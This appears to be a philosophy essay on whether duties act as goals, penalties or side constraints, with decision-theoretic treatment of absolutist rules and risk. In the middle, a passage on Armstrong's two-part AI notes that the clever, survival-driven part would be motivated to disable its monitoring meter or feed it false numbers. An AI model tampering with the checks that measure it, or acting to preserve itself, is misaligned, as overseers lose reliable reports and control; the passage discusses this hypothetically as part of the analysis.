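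The counter could reason in the same way about its own errors. Suppose that a hundred times a year, it thinks it would gain grains by breaking a promise. In 20 of these cases it is right, and would gain 1,000 grains. In the other 80 it has overlooked something, and would lose 500. If it trusts its judgement every time, it gains 20,000 grains and loses 40,000, so it would end the year 20,000 grains better off if it never broke a promise.

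The rule therefore holds when breaking it merely seems worthwhile, but not when the agent is certain that it is. If the hermit could reliably pick out the 20 genuine opportunities, the counter would break its promise in each of them, and Hare's archangel, if it wanted sand, would do so without help. J. J. C. Smart, another utilitarian, thought agents should act this way. In the 1950s he complained that someone who keeps a rule while knowing that breaking it would do more good is guilty of "rule worship".

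Hare wanted people to feel their principles more deeply than this suggests, so that they would hold firm under temptation. Williams objected that nobody can comfortably combine the two attitudes. A person acting honestly feels that honesty matters in itself, but when she steps back, she has to see it as a means to good results. If she really believes that, it is unclear why she would still feel that honesty matters in itself. Hare thought that we can think critically in quiet moments and rely on principles the rest of the time, but Williams doubted that a reflective person could keep the two kinds of thinking separate.

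### Rules that pay because they don't bend

Some rules are useful only if the agent will keep them even when it would gain by breaking them. David Gauthier made this the central idea of *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Suppose pairs of agents on the beach can agree to pool their labour. Each gets 2 if both keep the agreement and 1 if they make no agreement. An agent that cheats a partner who cooperates gets 3, and the partner gets 0. A *straightforward maximiser* cheats whenever it would gain by cheating. A *constrained maximiser* keeps its agreements with anyone it expects to do the same, and deals with nobody else.

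If nobody could tell the two types apart, it would be better to be a cheat. Gauthier supposed that people are partly transparent, or "translucent". Let half the agents be of each type, and let 80 per cent of the readings of character be correct. Two constrained maximisers then cooperate 80 per cent of the time and otherwise go their own ways, and a straightforward maximiser succeeds in cheating a constrained one 20 per cent of the time. The constrained maximiser can expect

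$$\tfrac12(0.8\times2+0.2\times1)+\tfrac12(0.8\times1+0.2\times0)=1.3,$$

and the straightforward maximiser can expect

$$\tfrac12(0.2\times3+0.8\times1)+\tfrac12\times1=1.2.$$

At 75 per cent accuracy the two types do equally well, and below that cheats do better. So whether an agent has reason to accept the constraint depends on how accurately others can tell which type it is.

Once the agent has accepted it, he will sometimes face a partner who has already done his share. Cheating him would now bring 3 instead of 2. Gauthier held that the agent should still keep the agreement, because it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to adopt. Derek Parfit disagreed. In an example from his *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer work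 on him. What he does under its influence is irrational, even though it was rational to take the drug.

Whoever is right about rationality, keeping the agreement at that moment is no longer a subgoal, because the agent knows that cheating would serve its utility function better and still doesn't cheat. Its utility function explains why it obeys the rule now only indirectly, by explaining why it came to have the rule.

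Trust between people often depends on why they keep their word. Suppose two people want to borrow a boat. One would never break her word, while the other has never broken his because he has always calculated that the damage to his reputation would outweigh the gain. Most owners would prefer to lend to the first, even though both have the same record. The second would keep the boat if he miscalculated once, or if he correctly judged that nobody could find out. He therefore has a selfish reason to become more like the first borrower, but the change has to be visible to others and hard to undo. If he could drop the rule whenever that benefited him, the owner would still be relying on his calculations.

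An agent won't always benefit from binding itself to a rule. It loses every real opportunity that the rule forbids, and it gains no trust in return if others can't tell that it is bound. When it does benefit, that is because it has stopped treating the rule as a subgoal. Someone who meets an agent that keeps its promises at a known loss therefore can't infer that it never had a utility function over sand, since it may have given itself the duty for the sake of that function.

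### Aims that someone else imposes

Armstrong's man who files papers at gunpoint is a purer case of someone pursuing a subgoal. He would want to learn whether the gun is loaded, which would not interest someone who values filing for its own sake. He would also be happy to forge the register if that were easier and safe, because he only needs the gunman to think that he has filed the papers.

Armstrong used the case to argue about what kinds of machine are possible. He thought that people's final goals vary enormously and that their subgoals seem to vary far more, since some people will do almost anything under threat or for pay. He proposed a single artificial intelligence with two parts, one acting as the gunman and the other as his victim. The first part needs only to measure progress towards some aim, such as the number of grains counted, and to punish or erase the second if progress is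 poor. The second has to be clever and to care above all about surviving. He argued that together they would form one intelligent system with the imposed aim as its final goal. In his 2012 draft, he headed the passage "Interim goals as terminal goals", meaning that a subgoal of the second part becomes a final goal of the whole.

Such a system might look much like the reluctant counter. Its clever part could believe that counting is wrong, say so to anyone who asked, and still carefully plan the next day's counting. But the agent could be either the clever part or the whole system. The clever part holds the belief, and it counts only to survive. The whole system has the final goal, if anything does, but the part that sets this goal is little more than a meter with a weapon attached and has no beliefs about right and wrong. The clever part would also have a motive to disable the meter or feed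 it false numbers, so the whole system would pursue the goal of counting grains only while the meter was hard to tamper with.

Armstrong expected the division not to last in a mind anything like a human one. Hostages sometimes come to share their captors' aims, and he thought the threatened part would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, making the gunman unnecessary. But it could adopt the goal without approving of it. If the clever part came to want a high tally for its own sake while its moral opinion stayed the same, it would be a reluctant counter in the full sense. It would no longer care whether the gun was loaded, and it would have stopped trying to forge the register.

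## The view that a duty limits goals and is not itself a goal

Many deontologists think that a duty limits how an agent may pursue its goals and is not itself a goal. They would therefore reject two ways of describing an agent that keeps its promises: that it subtracts points for each broken promise, and that it keeps promises as a means to doing its duty. Both treat promise-keeping as something the agent aims at. For example, a woman cycling to the shops for milk doesn't steal a faster bicycle on the way. Her goal is to get milk, not to avoid stealing, and the rule against theft limits how she may get it.

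The American philosopher Robert Nozick developed this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he called such duties side constraints. A side constraint rules out certain options, and the agent doesn't weigh it against its goals. Nozick contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", under which the goal is to minimise rights violations. Suppose a mob is burning down part of a town over an unsolved crime, and would go home if the sheriff hanged somebody. If the sheriff's goal is to minimise violations, he ought to hang a man he knows to be innocent, since the mob will otherwise commit dozens of violations. If the man's right not to be hanged is a side constraint, the sheriff must not hang him, even to prevent those violations.

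Nozick took his rationale from Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means. We may do almost anything to a tool that helps us reach our ends. Nozick observed that Kant told each of us not to treat people as tools, rather than telling us to *minimise* such treatment, since minimising it might require treating somebody as a tool.

Nozick also appealed to the fact that people lead separate lives. Someone who goes to the dentist bears some pain now to have less later, so the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. The innocent man loses the only life he has, and other people benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* identifies a gap in this argument. If one person's losses and another's gains don't add up to a single sum, then nobody has to sacrifice himself for a larger total, but it doesn't follow that imposing the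 sacrifice on someone wrongs him. The entry finds Nozick's support for that further claim suggestive but not compelling.

### Deletion and penalties

An agent with side constraints can choose by a simple procedure:

1. List the available options.
2. Delete every option that duty forbids.
3. From what remains, choose the option that best serves the agent's goals.

Economists who model moral norms face a similar choice of method. As Tippit (2014), in *Modeling exogenous moral norms*, explains, a constraint divides the possible options into feasible and non-feasible ones, and moral rules "feel like" constraints. The alternative is to put the rule into the agent's preferences as a penalty. The agent then deletes nothing and picks the option with the highest value of

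$$EU(a)-P\cdot v(a),$$

where $v(a)$ is 1 if the option breaks the duty and 0 if it doesn't, and $P$ is the size of the penalty.

Suppose a counter whose goal is a high tally has promised a villager to stay out of a fenced plot. The open beach will yield 40,000 grains this week. The table shows what the counter does for plots of different sizes, both when breaking the promise carries a penalty worth 50,000 grains and when entering the plot is deleted from its options.

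| Grains in the fenced plot | Score after the penalty | Choice with a penalty | Choice with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 10,000 | Open beach | Open beach |
| 85,000 | 35,000 | Open beach | Open beach |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | Fenced plot | Open beach |
| 10,000,000 | 9,950,000 | Fenced plot | Open beach |

The counter with a penalty breaks its promise once the plot offers over 50,000 grains more than the beach. Raising the penalty to a million only raises the threshold, so a plot of 1,040,001 grains would still make it break the promise. A counter that deletes the plot from its list before comparing yields keeps its promise however large the plot is.

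The counter that deletes would also give up more grain for permission to dig than the counter with a penalty would. Suppose the plot holds 100,000 grains, and the villager offers to release the counter from its promise for a share of the harvest. Without a release, the counter with a penalty would dig anyway and take a penalty of 50,000, so it would hand over at most 50,000 grains. The counter that deletes would never break its promise and would get only the beach's 40,000, so it would hand over up to 60,000.

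Nozick didn't always treat constraints as strictly deleting options. In a footnote, he left open whether a constraint might give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that in one chapter he let people cross some of each other's moral boundaries without consent, as long as they paid full compensation. Such a right puts a price on an action instead of ruling it out. Yet in the same chapter he remarked that such a system uses people as means.

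Another way to handle catastrophes is to write the exceptions into the rule. *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* describes this approach, which Portmore takes from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A constraint might forbid killing an innocent person unless doing so saves at least 1,000 lives. The agent then deletes the killing from the list if it would save 999 people and leaves it there if it would save 1,000.

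This makes deletion much less extreme, but the agent has to know which cases are exceptions. Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, distinguishes rights that settle what others may do from rights that only help to settle it and that other considerations can defeat. He suggests that the second kind may be more basic. If he is right, an agent often has to weigh considerations before it knows what to delete, and the deletion only records the result.

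### Choosing what one doesn't prefer

A side constraint sometimes makes an agent pass over an option it likes better than the one it takes. The economist Amartya Sen argued in "Rational Fools" (1977) that people often do this, and that other economists had no good way to describe it. According to *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005), his argument depends on a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Your concern about torture is sympathy if hearing about it makes you ill, and commitment if it doesn't upset you but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes acting on a commitment as choosing an option whose outcome one doesn't subjectively prefer.

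An agent with a utility function can act against its own *welfare*, as a counter does when it ruins its back for a higher tally. But Sen also meant something stronger. According to Peacock, in *Conclusion*, he refused to assume that each of an agent's choices serves some goal of her own, even an unselfish one. Two people who would each gain by cheating the other can both achieve their real goals better if they follow a moral rule and act *as if* they had different goals.

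Sen illustrated commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy lets his friend choose, and the friend takes the large apple. When the boy protests, his friend asks which apple he would have taken. The boy says the small one, and his friend replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. If the boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's pleasure pleases him, then he has lost nothing. But perhaps he wanted the large apple and would have left it only because taking it is rude. Peacock discusses an account in which the boy is following a norm, and argues that commitment is connected with agent-relativity. Good manners limit what each boy himself may take, and the boy can resent his friend's breach of them while wishing he had the large apple.

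Sen criticised economists for giving each person one preference ordering and expecting it to represent the person's interests, welfare, opinion of what should be done and actual choices. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes a passage in which he wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Describing the reluctant counter, which chooses what it thinks it shouldn't, requires at least the distinction between an agent's choices and its opinion of what should be done.

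Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, shares many of Sen's complaints but would keep a single notion of preference and study the many factors that determine it. In that spirit, one could say that the boy likes the large apple better but prefers the small one once he takes manners into account, so he doesn't choose against his preference. Part of this disagreement is about what "preference" means. The rest is about whether the rule changes how strongly he favours each apple or removes the large one from his options before he compares them.

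### Heath's place for norms

In *Following the Rules*, the philosopher Joseph Heath modified rational choice theory by adding norms as a separate element alongside the usual beliefs and desires. Swindal (2013) explains in *Norms and Causes* that Heath argued agents reasoning about means and ends also need deontic constraints to make rational decisions in complex social situations.

Joseph Mendola describes two such situations in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Following the Rules*, a review of the book. Sometimes the best choice for each person depends on what everyone else will do, and their desires alone don't settle it. At other times, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by cheating, but all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Heath argued that punishment, altruism and long-range planning don't solve these problems. He credited people with a "normative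 control system", a higher-order preference that gives reasons from social norms a certain weight against reasons from desires. A simple formula of this kind is

$$V(a)=EU(a)+w\cdot n(a),$$

where $EU(a)$ covers the outcomes the agent desires, $n(a)$ measures how well the act itself complies with the norms the agent accepts, and $w$ is the weight it gives them.

The agents on the beach agree to pool their labour. With a cooperative partner, keeping the agreement brings 2 and cheating brings 3. If complying scores 1 and the weight is 1.5, keeping the agreement is worth 3.5, so the agent complies. It doesn't need to desire anything it would lose by cheating.

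But if cheating brought 4, the agent would cheat. A norm in Heath's model therefore works more like a penalty than like Nozick's deletion. Heath and Nozick agree that a norm isn't one more thing the agent wants, but in Heath's model a strong enough desire can outweigh it.

### One violation to prevent five

If killing is so terrible, it seems strange to forbid one killing that would prevent five others. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. In a blog post, *Moral Goals vs. Side-Constraints* (2005), Richard Chappell argued that someone who refuses to violate one minor right, even to protect many people's rights, isn't protecting anybody and seems to care more about rules than about human welfare.

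Chappell also used an argument from Derek Parfit. Suppose two people are each about to commit five violations, and each can prevent either one of her own or three of the other's. If each prevents one of her own, each commits four. If each prevents three of the other's, each commits only two. A morality that tells everyone to minimise her own violations can therefore lead everyone to commit more of them.

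A deontologist can answer that a constraint doesn't give anyone the *aim* of having few violations, so nobody who respects it has failed to achieve an aim. Chappell anticipated this answer but found it odd to deny that we have moral aims, and the denial does have an odd result. Most conscientious people would give up one grain of sand today to stop themselves from breaking a promise tomorrow, but an agent that merely deletes forbidden options would not, even if it expected to break the promise.

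Nozick's answer is based on respect for persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the apparent paradox to two assumptions he rejects: that acts are wrong because their results are bad, and that the deaths of several people add up to something worse than the death of one. For Nozick, killing the one is wrong because that person is an end in himself. If anyone could permissibly kill him to prevent more killings, nobody would be inviolable, including the other five. Otsuka (2011), in *Are deontological constraints irrational?*, reports that most deontologists treat as fundamental Saint Paul's doctrine that it is objectionable to do evil so that good will come of it.

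The five might fairly reply that they would rather be alive than inviolable. This shows that they have a great deal at stake, but it doesn't show that they may use the sixth person's life, which is the point in dispute.

Critics often add that a deontologist who lets five people die is only keeping her own hands clean. Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, thinks deontologists invite this charge if they say their own truthfulness has a special value for them. In his view, everyone's truthfulness is equally valuable, but people are accountable for different things. Someone who could stop five lies only by lying would be accountable for her own lie, but not for failing to stop the other five.

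### Portmore's case for a ranking

Portmore accepts that we should usually refuse to commit one violation to prevent several by others, but he argues that a ranking of outcomes relative to the agent explains this better than side constraints do. His opponents already think that agents should have ends such as keeping their promises, because otherwise they couldn't explain why someone who breaks a trivial promise to save a life should still feel some regret. They also think that agents should promote such ends when nothing forbids it. Portmore argues that these two ideas yield every plausible verdict if the ends are suitably weighted. For instance, someone who promised to help a friend move house may break that promise if doing so saves someone's limb or prevents a thousand comparable breaches by others, whereas the deletion model would need a list of exceptions to allow this.

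It isn't obvious that the ranking is simpler, because somebody has to supply the weights, and weights that reproduce a complicated list of exceptions may be just as complicated. Portmore also accepts that one could rank keeping a duty above all other ends, whatever the amounts at stake, and so match the verdicts of a side constraint. Portmore would still say that we shouldn't break promises because we ought to have the end of keeping them, whereas a side-constraint theorist would say that the prohibition explains why we ought to have that end.

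Portmore's deeper argument is that whenever someone acts intentionally, she aims to make the world go a certain way, even if only to make it one in which she goes for a run. So if she ought to have certain ends, and one option would achieve them better than another, she ought to choose that option. Portmore finds this "quite difficult to deny". Hurley denies it in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, and criticizes the outcome-centred accounts of reasons and action behind it. The cyclist example supports Hurley, because she has an aim in riding to the shops, but it doesn't follow that each limit on how she gets there is another aim.

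Unclear cases cause more trouble for side constraints. Portmore imagines Lupe, who said something at a party that may or may not have been a promise to vote for Candidate X. She was so drunk that there is no fact about whether she promised. The deletion procedure requires that each option either definitely breaks a promise or definitely doesn't, and voting against X does neither. If we rank the options instead, we can give some value to its being definitely true that Lupe broke no promise, and weigh that against electing a better candidate. A cautious deontologist could also delete all the doubtful options, but then a remark that barely resembled a promise would bind Lupe as firmly as a signed contract.

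Kamm objects to views like Portmore's with a case in which the agent has already acted wrongly. A man has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a bystander and lays the body over it. If his overriding end is to minimise his own killings, he should shoot, which seems monstrous. Portmore replies that the relevant end is not to treat people merely as means. The man has already treated the five that way and can't undo it, so he can now choose only whether to treat a sixth person the same way.

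Portmore then offers a case of his own, taken from an earlier study. Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house in the same week, but he can help only Mark or both Bill and Frank. Intuitively, he should keep two promises and break one. But he shouldn't break his promise to Mark so that another person, David, can keep two. Portmore concludes that the constraint comes from Joe's special responsibility for his own conduct, not from the inviolability of the people he made promises to.

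The deletion procedure works better in Joe's case than Portmore allows. If every option breaks a promise, the procedure deletes them all and Joe needs an emergency rule, the obvious one being to break as few promises as he can. In the case with David, Joe has an option that breaks no promise of his own, and he should take it. The difficulty returns if Mark moves on Monday and the others move later in the week. On Monday, Joe can help Mark without yet breaking his word to anyone, so under the procedure he should, and by the time Bill and Frank ring it may be too late to help them.

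### The two counters

The reluctant counter is easy to describe on this view. It lists its options, marks the ones duty forbids, and then chooses as though it hadn't marked them. Sen's committed agent does the reverse, following a rule that conflicts with her own goal. The counter may still respect other constraints, such as a duty not to lie to the islanders about a project it thinks it shouldn't be pursuing.

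Being easy to describe doesn't prove that the agent is possible, since an internalist can still doubt that an agent accepts a rule it never acts on. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Heath denies that people ever intentionally act against their best judgement. He compares some apparent cases to out-of-control impulses and explains others by people's tendency to discount the future very steeply in the short term. Neither explanation fits a sand counter that plans for years. On his model, the counter more likely gives its norm some weight but gives the sand more, which makes it reluctant but not weak-willed.

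The dutiful counter is much harder to fit into this view. Suppose it could count 900 grains today by hand, 1,400 with a sieve, or 2,000 with a sieve by day and a lamp after dark. Its duty to count as many as it can rules out every option except the last, so it has no choice left to make based on its goals. One could still word the duty as a limit, "never count less than you could", but one could word any goal that way. A duty to count at least 1,000 grains a day would be a real limit, because it would leave the counter free to decide whether to work after dark.

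Even so, the duty to maximise has one feature of a constraint. Portmore says that a moral view contains a restriction on a kind of act if it forbids the act even when it would prevent two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable. The dutiful counter may not undercount by 500 grains even if that would stop two other counters from each undercounting by 500. Classical utilitarianism contains no such restriction, because it requires everyone to maximise total happiness, and causing a loss that prevents two equal losses isn't a failure to maximise.

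Suppose the counter can either count 1,000 grains today and, being tired, only 200 tomorrow, or rest today and count 1,500 tomorrow. If its duty is to count as many as it can *each day*, it works today and finishes with 1,200. This duty acts like a side constraint, since the counter may not fall short now for the sake of a higher total later. If its duty is instead to have the highest total at the end, the duty acts just like a goal, and the counter rests today to finish with 1,500.

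Nozick described agents who maximise a goal within constraints, but he did not commit himself to the idea that morality makes any goals mandatory. If the counter has a duty to aim for a high total and a duty never to crush a turtle egg, the duty to the turtles limits its goals, but the duty to count is itself one of those goals.

### Reasons without a goal

Suppose the counter in the fenced plot example wants only sand, the villager has left for good, and nobody will ever find out who dug there. None of the counter's goals gives it a reason to keep its promise, so it is unclear whether it has any reason to do so.

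Some theories imply that it has none. Darwall (2022) distinguishes two kinds of theory of rationality. One begins with what rational conduct should accomplish. The other begins with an ideal of the rational person and counts conduct as rational if it fits that person's principles. On the second kind of theory, the promise can give the counter a reason directly. Darwall thinks this distinction partly explains why Gauthier and Parfit disagreed about whether it is rational to maximise one's own utility.

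A reader who commented on Chappell's post went further and suggested, following Korsgaard, that respecting other people's rights is part of acting for reasons at all. Chappell doubted that anyone could successfully defend this claim. Heath makes a similar argument that assumes less. On this argument, anyone who asks whether it is rational to be moral is already following norms of reasoning, and so can't reject rule-following as such. Mendola objects that he has known people who were committed to norms of reasoning but not to the core of any morality. The counter could likewise be careful about evidence and arithmetic and still see no reason to keep its promise.

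Heath's style of argument works better against the claim that *every* reason depends on a goal. People who make this claim usually think that an agent ought to take the means to its goals. But the counter wants only sand, so taking the means to its goals isn't one of its goals. If it were, the counter would need a further requirement to take the means to *that* goal. At least one requirement therefore seems to apply to the counter without depending on a goal, so the lack of a goal isn't enough reason to dismiss the promise. To show that the promise binds the counter, a deontologist still has to defend something like Nozick's claim about what people owe one another.

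## Whether agents bound by duty satisfy the axioms of utility theory

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that any agent whose preferences meet their axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, whatever it has in mind when it chooses. An agent that rules out forbidden options before comparing yields may therefore still be a utility maximiser, even though no amount of sand would make it choose one of those options. We can check the axioms one at a time to see which of them a duty makes an agent break. Different duties break different axioms, and some break none.

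### The four axioms

The axioms concern lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too. Write $p\succsim q$ if the agent likes lottery $p$ at least as much as $q$, and $p\sim q$ if it is indifferent between them. The expression $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)q$ stands for a lottery that yields $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and $q$ otherwise. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the axioms in roughly this form, for all lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$:

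- *Completeness.* Either $p\succsim q$ or $q\succsim p$, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity.* If $p\succsim q$ and $q\succsim r$, then $p\succsim r$.
- *Continuity.* If $p\succsim q\succsim r$, then $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r\sim q$ for some $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.
- *Independence.* For any $\alpha$ below 1, $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)q\succsim\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r$ exactly when $q\succsim r$. If two lotteries have a part in common, only the parts that differ affect the choice.

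The traveller who rated Bangkok equal to a 3/4 chance of Cardiff depended on Continuity, which guarantees that there is some such chance to find. The theorem says that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that

$$p\succsim q\iff\sum_o p(o)\,u(o)\ \ge\ \sum_o q(o)\,u(o),$$

where $p(o)$ is the probability that lottery $p$ gives to outcome $o$. Any other function that represents the same preferences has the form $au+b$, with $a$ above zero. The theorem holds in both directions, so an agent that breaks even one axiom has no utility function in this sense.

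None of the axioms involves right and wrong. The reluctant counter can satisfy all four if it bets consistently on grains, because its belief that counting is wrong never affects its choices. Agents whose duties affect their choices have more trouble satisfying them.

### A duty that no amount of good can outweigh

Take an agent that accepts no risk whatever of violating some duty, and consider three outcomes:

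- *A*: no violation, and 1 unit of good
- *B*: no violation, and no good
- *C*: a violation, and 100 units of good

The agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires that some mixture of A and C be exactly as attractive to the agent as B. But the agent prefers B to any mixture that includes a chance of C, however small. If the chance of C is zero, the mixture is just A, which the agent prefers to B. No mixture is exactly as attractive as B, so Continuity fails.

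The same thing happens if we try to fit numbers to the case. Let A have a utility of 1, B of 0 and C of $-c$. A mixture with a chance $\varepsilon$ of C then has an expected utility of

$$(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon c,$$

which is above 0 whenever $\varepsilon<1/(1+c)$. If $c$ is 999,999, the agent accepts the mixture once the chance of a violation drops below one in a million. A larger $c$ makes it more cautious, but no finite $c$ makes it refuse every risk.

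Colyvan, Cox and Steele represented absolute prohibitions with a utility of minus infinity. This makes the agent refuse every risk of a violation, but Tarsney describes side effects in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. A one-in-a-billion chance of a violation has the same expected utility as a certain violation, minus infinity. If fulfilling a duty also has a utility of plus infinity, and every real option has some chance of each, then no option has a defined expected utility. An infinite penalty also breaks the Independence axiom. If C is a violation, an even chance of A or C has the same expected utility as an even chance of B or C, even though the agent prefers A to B.

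In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped Continuity and proved that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms still maximises expected utility, except that each outcome has a list of numbers in order of priority. The agent compares the first numbers and looks at the second only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first is the same. Philosophers call this lexical priority. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered the idea.

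For the three outcomes above, let the first number be minus the number of violations and the second the amount of good. A is then $(0,1)$, B is $(0,0)$ and C is $(-1,100)$. A mixture with one chance in a thousand of C comes to

$$0.999\,(0,1)+0.001\,(-1,100)=(-0.001,\ 1.099).$$

The mixture promises more good than B, but B has the higher first number, so the agent chooses B.

Shakerinava and colleagues work out such rankings for machines that act in a series of steps. In one example, an agent crosses a small map where leaving certain squares carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The agent gives up a large reward when it starts from a square where the route to the reward is riskier than the alternative, but goes for the reward when it starts from a square where both directions are equally safe. Their axiom for this case treats all disasters as equally bad, and an agent no longer cares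 about anything else once a disaster has certainly happened. Armstrong's 1-or-0 function has the same defect. Counting violations, as in the example above, avoids this defect, but an agent that counts them will break one promise today to avoid breaking two next week.

The larger problem is that two real options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of breaking a duty. Suppose the counter has promised to keep out of the fenced plot. It has one chance in a billion of straying in by mistake if it works at the west end of the beach, and two chances in a billion at the east end. Under lexical priority it works at the west end, even if the sand at the east end is ten times easier to count. If staying in bed carries less risk still, it does that instead of counting. The second number, which was supposed to represent the agent's goals, therefore almost never affects what it does.

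### How much risk a duty allows

An absolutist therefore needs to say how probable a violation has to be before the duty applies. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers. If any chance is enough, nearly everything is wrong, because almost any act might break a forgotten promise. If only certainty is enough, the duty almost never applies, because hardly anything is certain. The remaining answer is a threshold probability between these two.

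In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) raised a dilemma for thresholds. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on separate paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting him. You believe you ought to kill someone who is deliberately attacking others, but must never kill an innocent person. You can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

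Suppose you may shoot if you are at least 95 per cent sure that you won't be killing an innocent person. You are 96 per cent sure about each skier, and the two probabilities are independent. You may then shoot the one on the left, and you may shoot the one on the right. But the probability that neither is innocent is

$$0.96\times0.96=0.9216,$$

which is below the threshold, so you may not shoot both. Yet shooting both is nothing more than shooting the one and shooting the other. Huemer calls the principle at stake "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if each of two acts is appropriate whether or not one performs the other, performing both is appropriate. Courts face the problem on a larger scale. Anscombe held that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. A court that convicts a hundred defendants, each 96 per cent likely to be guilty, has about a 98 per cent chance of punishing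 at least one who isn't.

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008), Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the dilemma wrongly combines the risks to different people. They ground the constraint in what each individual is entitled to object to. The skier on the left can object to a 4 per cent chance of being killed while innocent. Shooting the other skier as well doesn't raise that chance, so it gives him no new complaint, and neither skier faces a risk of 7.84 per cent. They conclude that if each shot is permissible, shooting both skiers is permissible too.

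This answer works well for duties owed to separate people, but less well when the small risks all fall on the same person or when the duty isn't owed to anyone in particular. If someone who has vowed never to say anything false makes two independent statements, each 96 per cent likely to be true, the chance that both are true is again 92.16 per cent, and there are no separate victims to consider.

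Tarsney keeps the threshold and tries to explain where it comes from. Suppose I may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, and I have a ticket to a game. Apart from any promise, painting is worth 5 to me and the game 20. An absolutist ranks keeping a promise above both and breaking one below both. If there is a 50 per cent chance that I promised, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and it is certain to reach 5, while the game has only a 50 per cent chance of doing so. Any reason to choose the game is then at least as strong a reason to paint, so the argument rules out the game. If the chance that I promised is 49 per cent, the game has a 51 per cent chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49 per cent chance, so the argument no longer rules out the game.

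The argument has the advantage of needing no multiplication or infinite numbers, but it yields the same threshold of one half for white lies and for punishing the innocent. Tarsney admits that this is lax for a judge, though other principles could require more caution. He deals with the skiers by treating the shots as two separate choices, even for a marksman who can hit both men with a single bullet. This gives an odd result when the marksman can *only* hit both together. The marksman then faces one choice, with a risk of 7.84 per cent, and has to let twenty people die.

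Seth Lazar is more willing to use ordinary decision theory. In *Duty and Doubt*, he argues that its central tenets should not put deontologists off. He gives violations a large but finite negative value and calculates expected values. If killing an innocent person has a disvalue of 100 and saving ten people has a value of 10, each shot has an expected disvalue of 4 and a value of 10, and the two together have an expected disvalue of 8 and a value of 20. The verdict on the pair follows from the verdicts on its parts, so the dilemma disappears. So does absolutism, because saving enough people now justifies killing someone who is certain to be innocent. Tarsney complains that this gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. Lazar himself doesn't think expected value is enough. *Anton's Game* (2016) explores its shortcomings when the same risky choice is repeated, and *Deontological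 Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options* argues that permissions to favour or sacrifice one's own interests require a different decision rule, not just different values.

Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach also defended absolutism itself with orthodox expected utility theory, in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019). The two are compatible if the total value of lesser goods has an upper limit. Suppose a violation has a value of −100, and the value of cured headaches rises with their number towards a limit of 10. No number of cured headaches then justifies a violation that is certain to occur, or a risk of one above 10 per cent, but smaller risks can be worth taking. Since this is an ordinary utility function, the agent satisfies all four axioms.

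With a ceiling, though, whether one more cure is worth a small risk depends on how many headaches people have already cured, including strangers' headaches. More generally, Barrington (2022) proves in *Deontological decision theory* that, given modest assumptions, nobody can consistently hold both that some quantity of an important good outweighs any quantity of a trivial one and that we may ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect.

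Tenenbaum objects to the whole approach. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), he considers a driver taking food to a famine who could save days by crossing farmland. The driver may not cross when children often run about there, hidden from his high cab, but he must cross in the harvest season, when the farmers strictly keep children out. Tenenbaum argues that the two crossings are different acts, not the same act with a risk above or below some threshold, because deontological rules apply to what people intentionally do, and the risk affects what the driver is intentionally doing. If he is right, the axioms are hard even to apply, since they assume that the probability of an outcome can change without changing the outcome itself.

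### Barrington's rounding rule

Mitchell Barrington's *Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes a version of lexical priority that tolerates small risks. The agent calculates the expected weight of its duty violations, rounds it, and uses expected value to break ties. Suppose killing one person has a weight of −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest tenth. A 1 per cent risk of killing someone on the way to the supermarket has an expected weight of −0.01, which rounds to zero, so the agent may drive there if the trip is worth it.

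Barrington rounds only after multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity, so a tiny risk to a billion people still counts heavily. Under other proposals, which ignore small probabilities, an agent wouldn't care whether a tiny risk threatened one life or a billion. Barrington's rule also works better when every option is dangerous. If two acts each carry about a 50 per cent risk of killing someone, and the slightly riskier one cures a billion headaches, their expected harms will usually round to the same number, so the agent will choose the act that cures the headaches.

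The case of the two skiers is still a problem. A 4 per cent risk rounds to zero, but two such risks add up to −0.08, which rounds to −0.1. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. The agent could then shoot one skier but not the other, and which of them lived might depend on which one it happened to aim at first.

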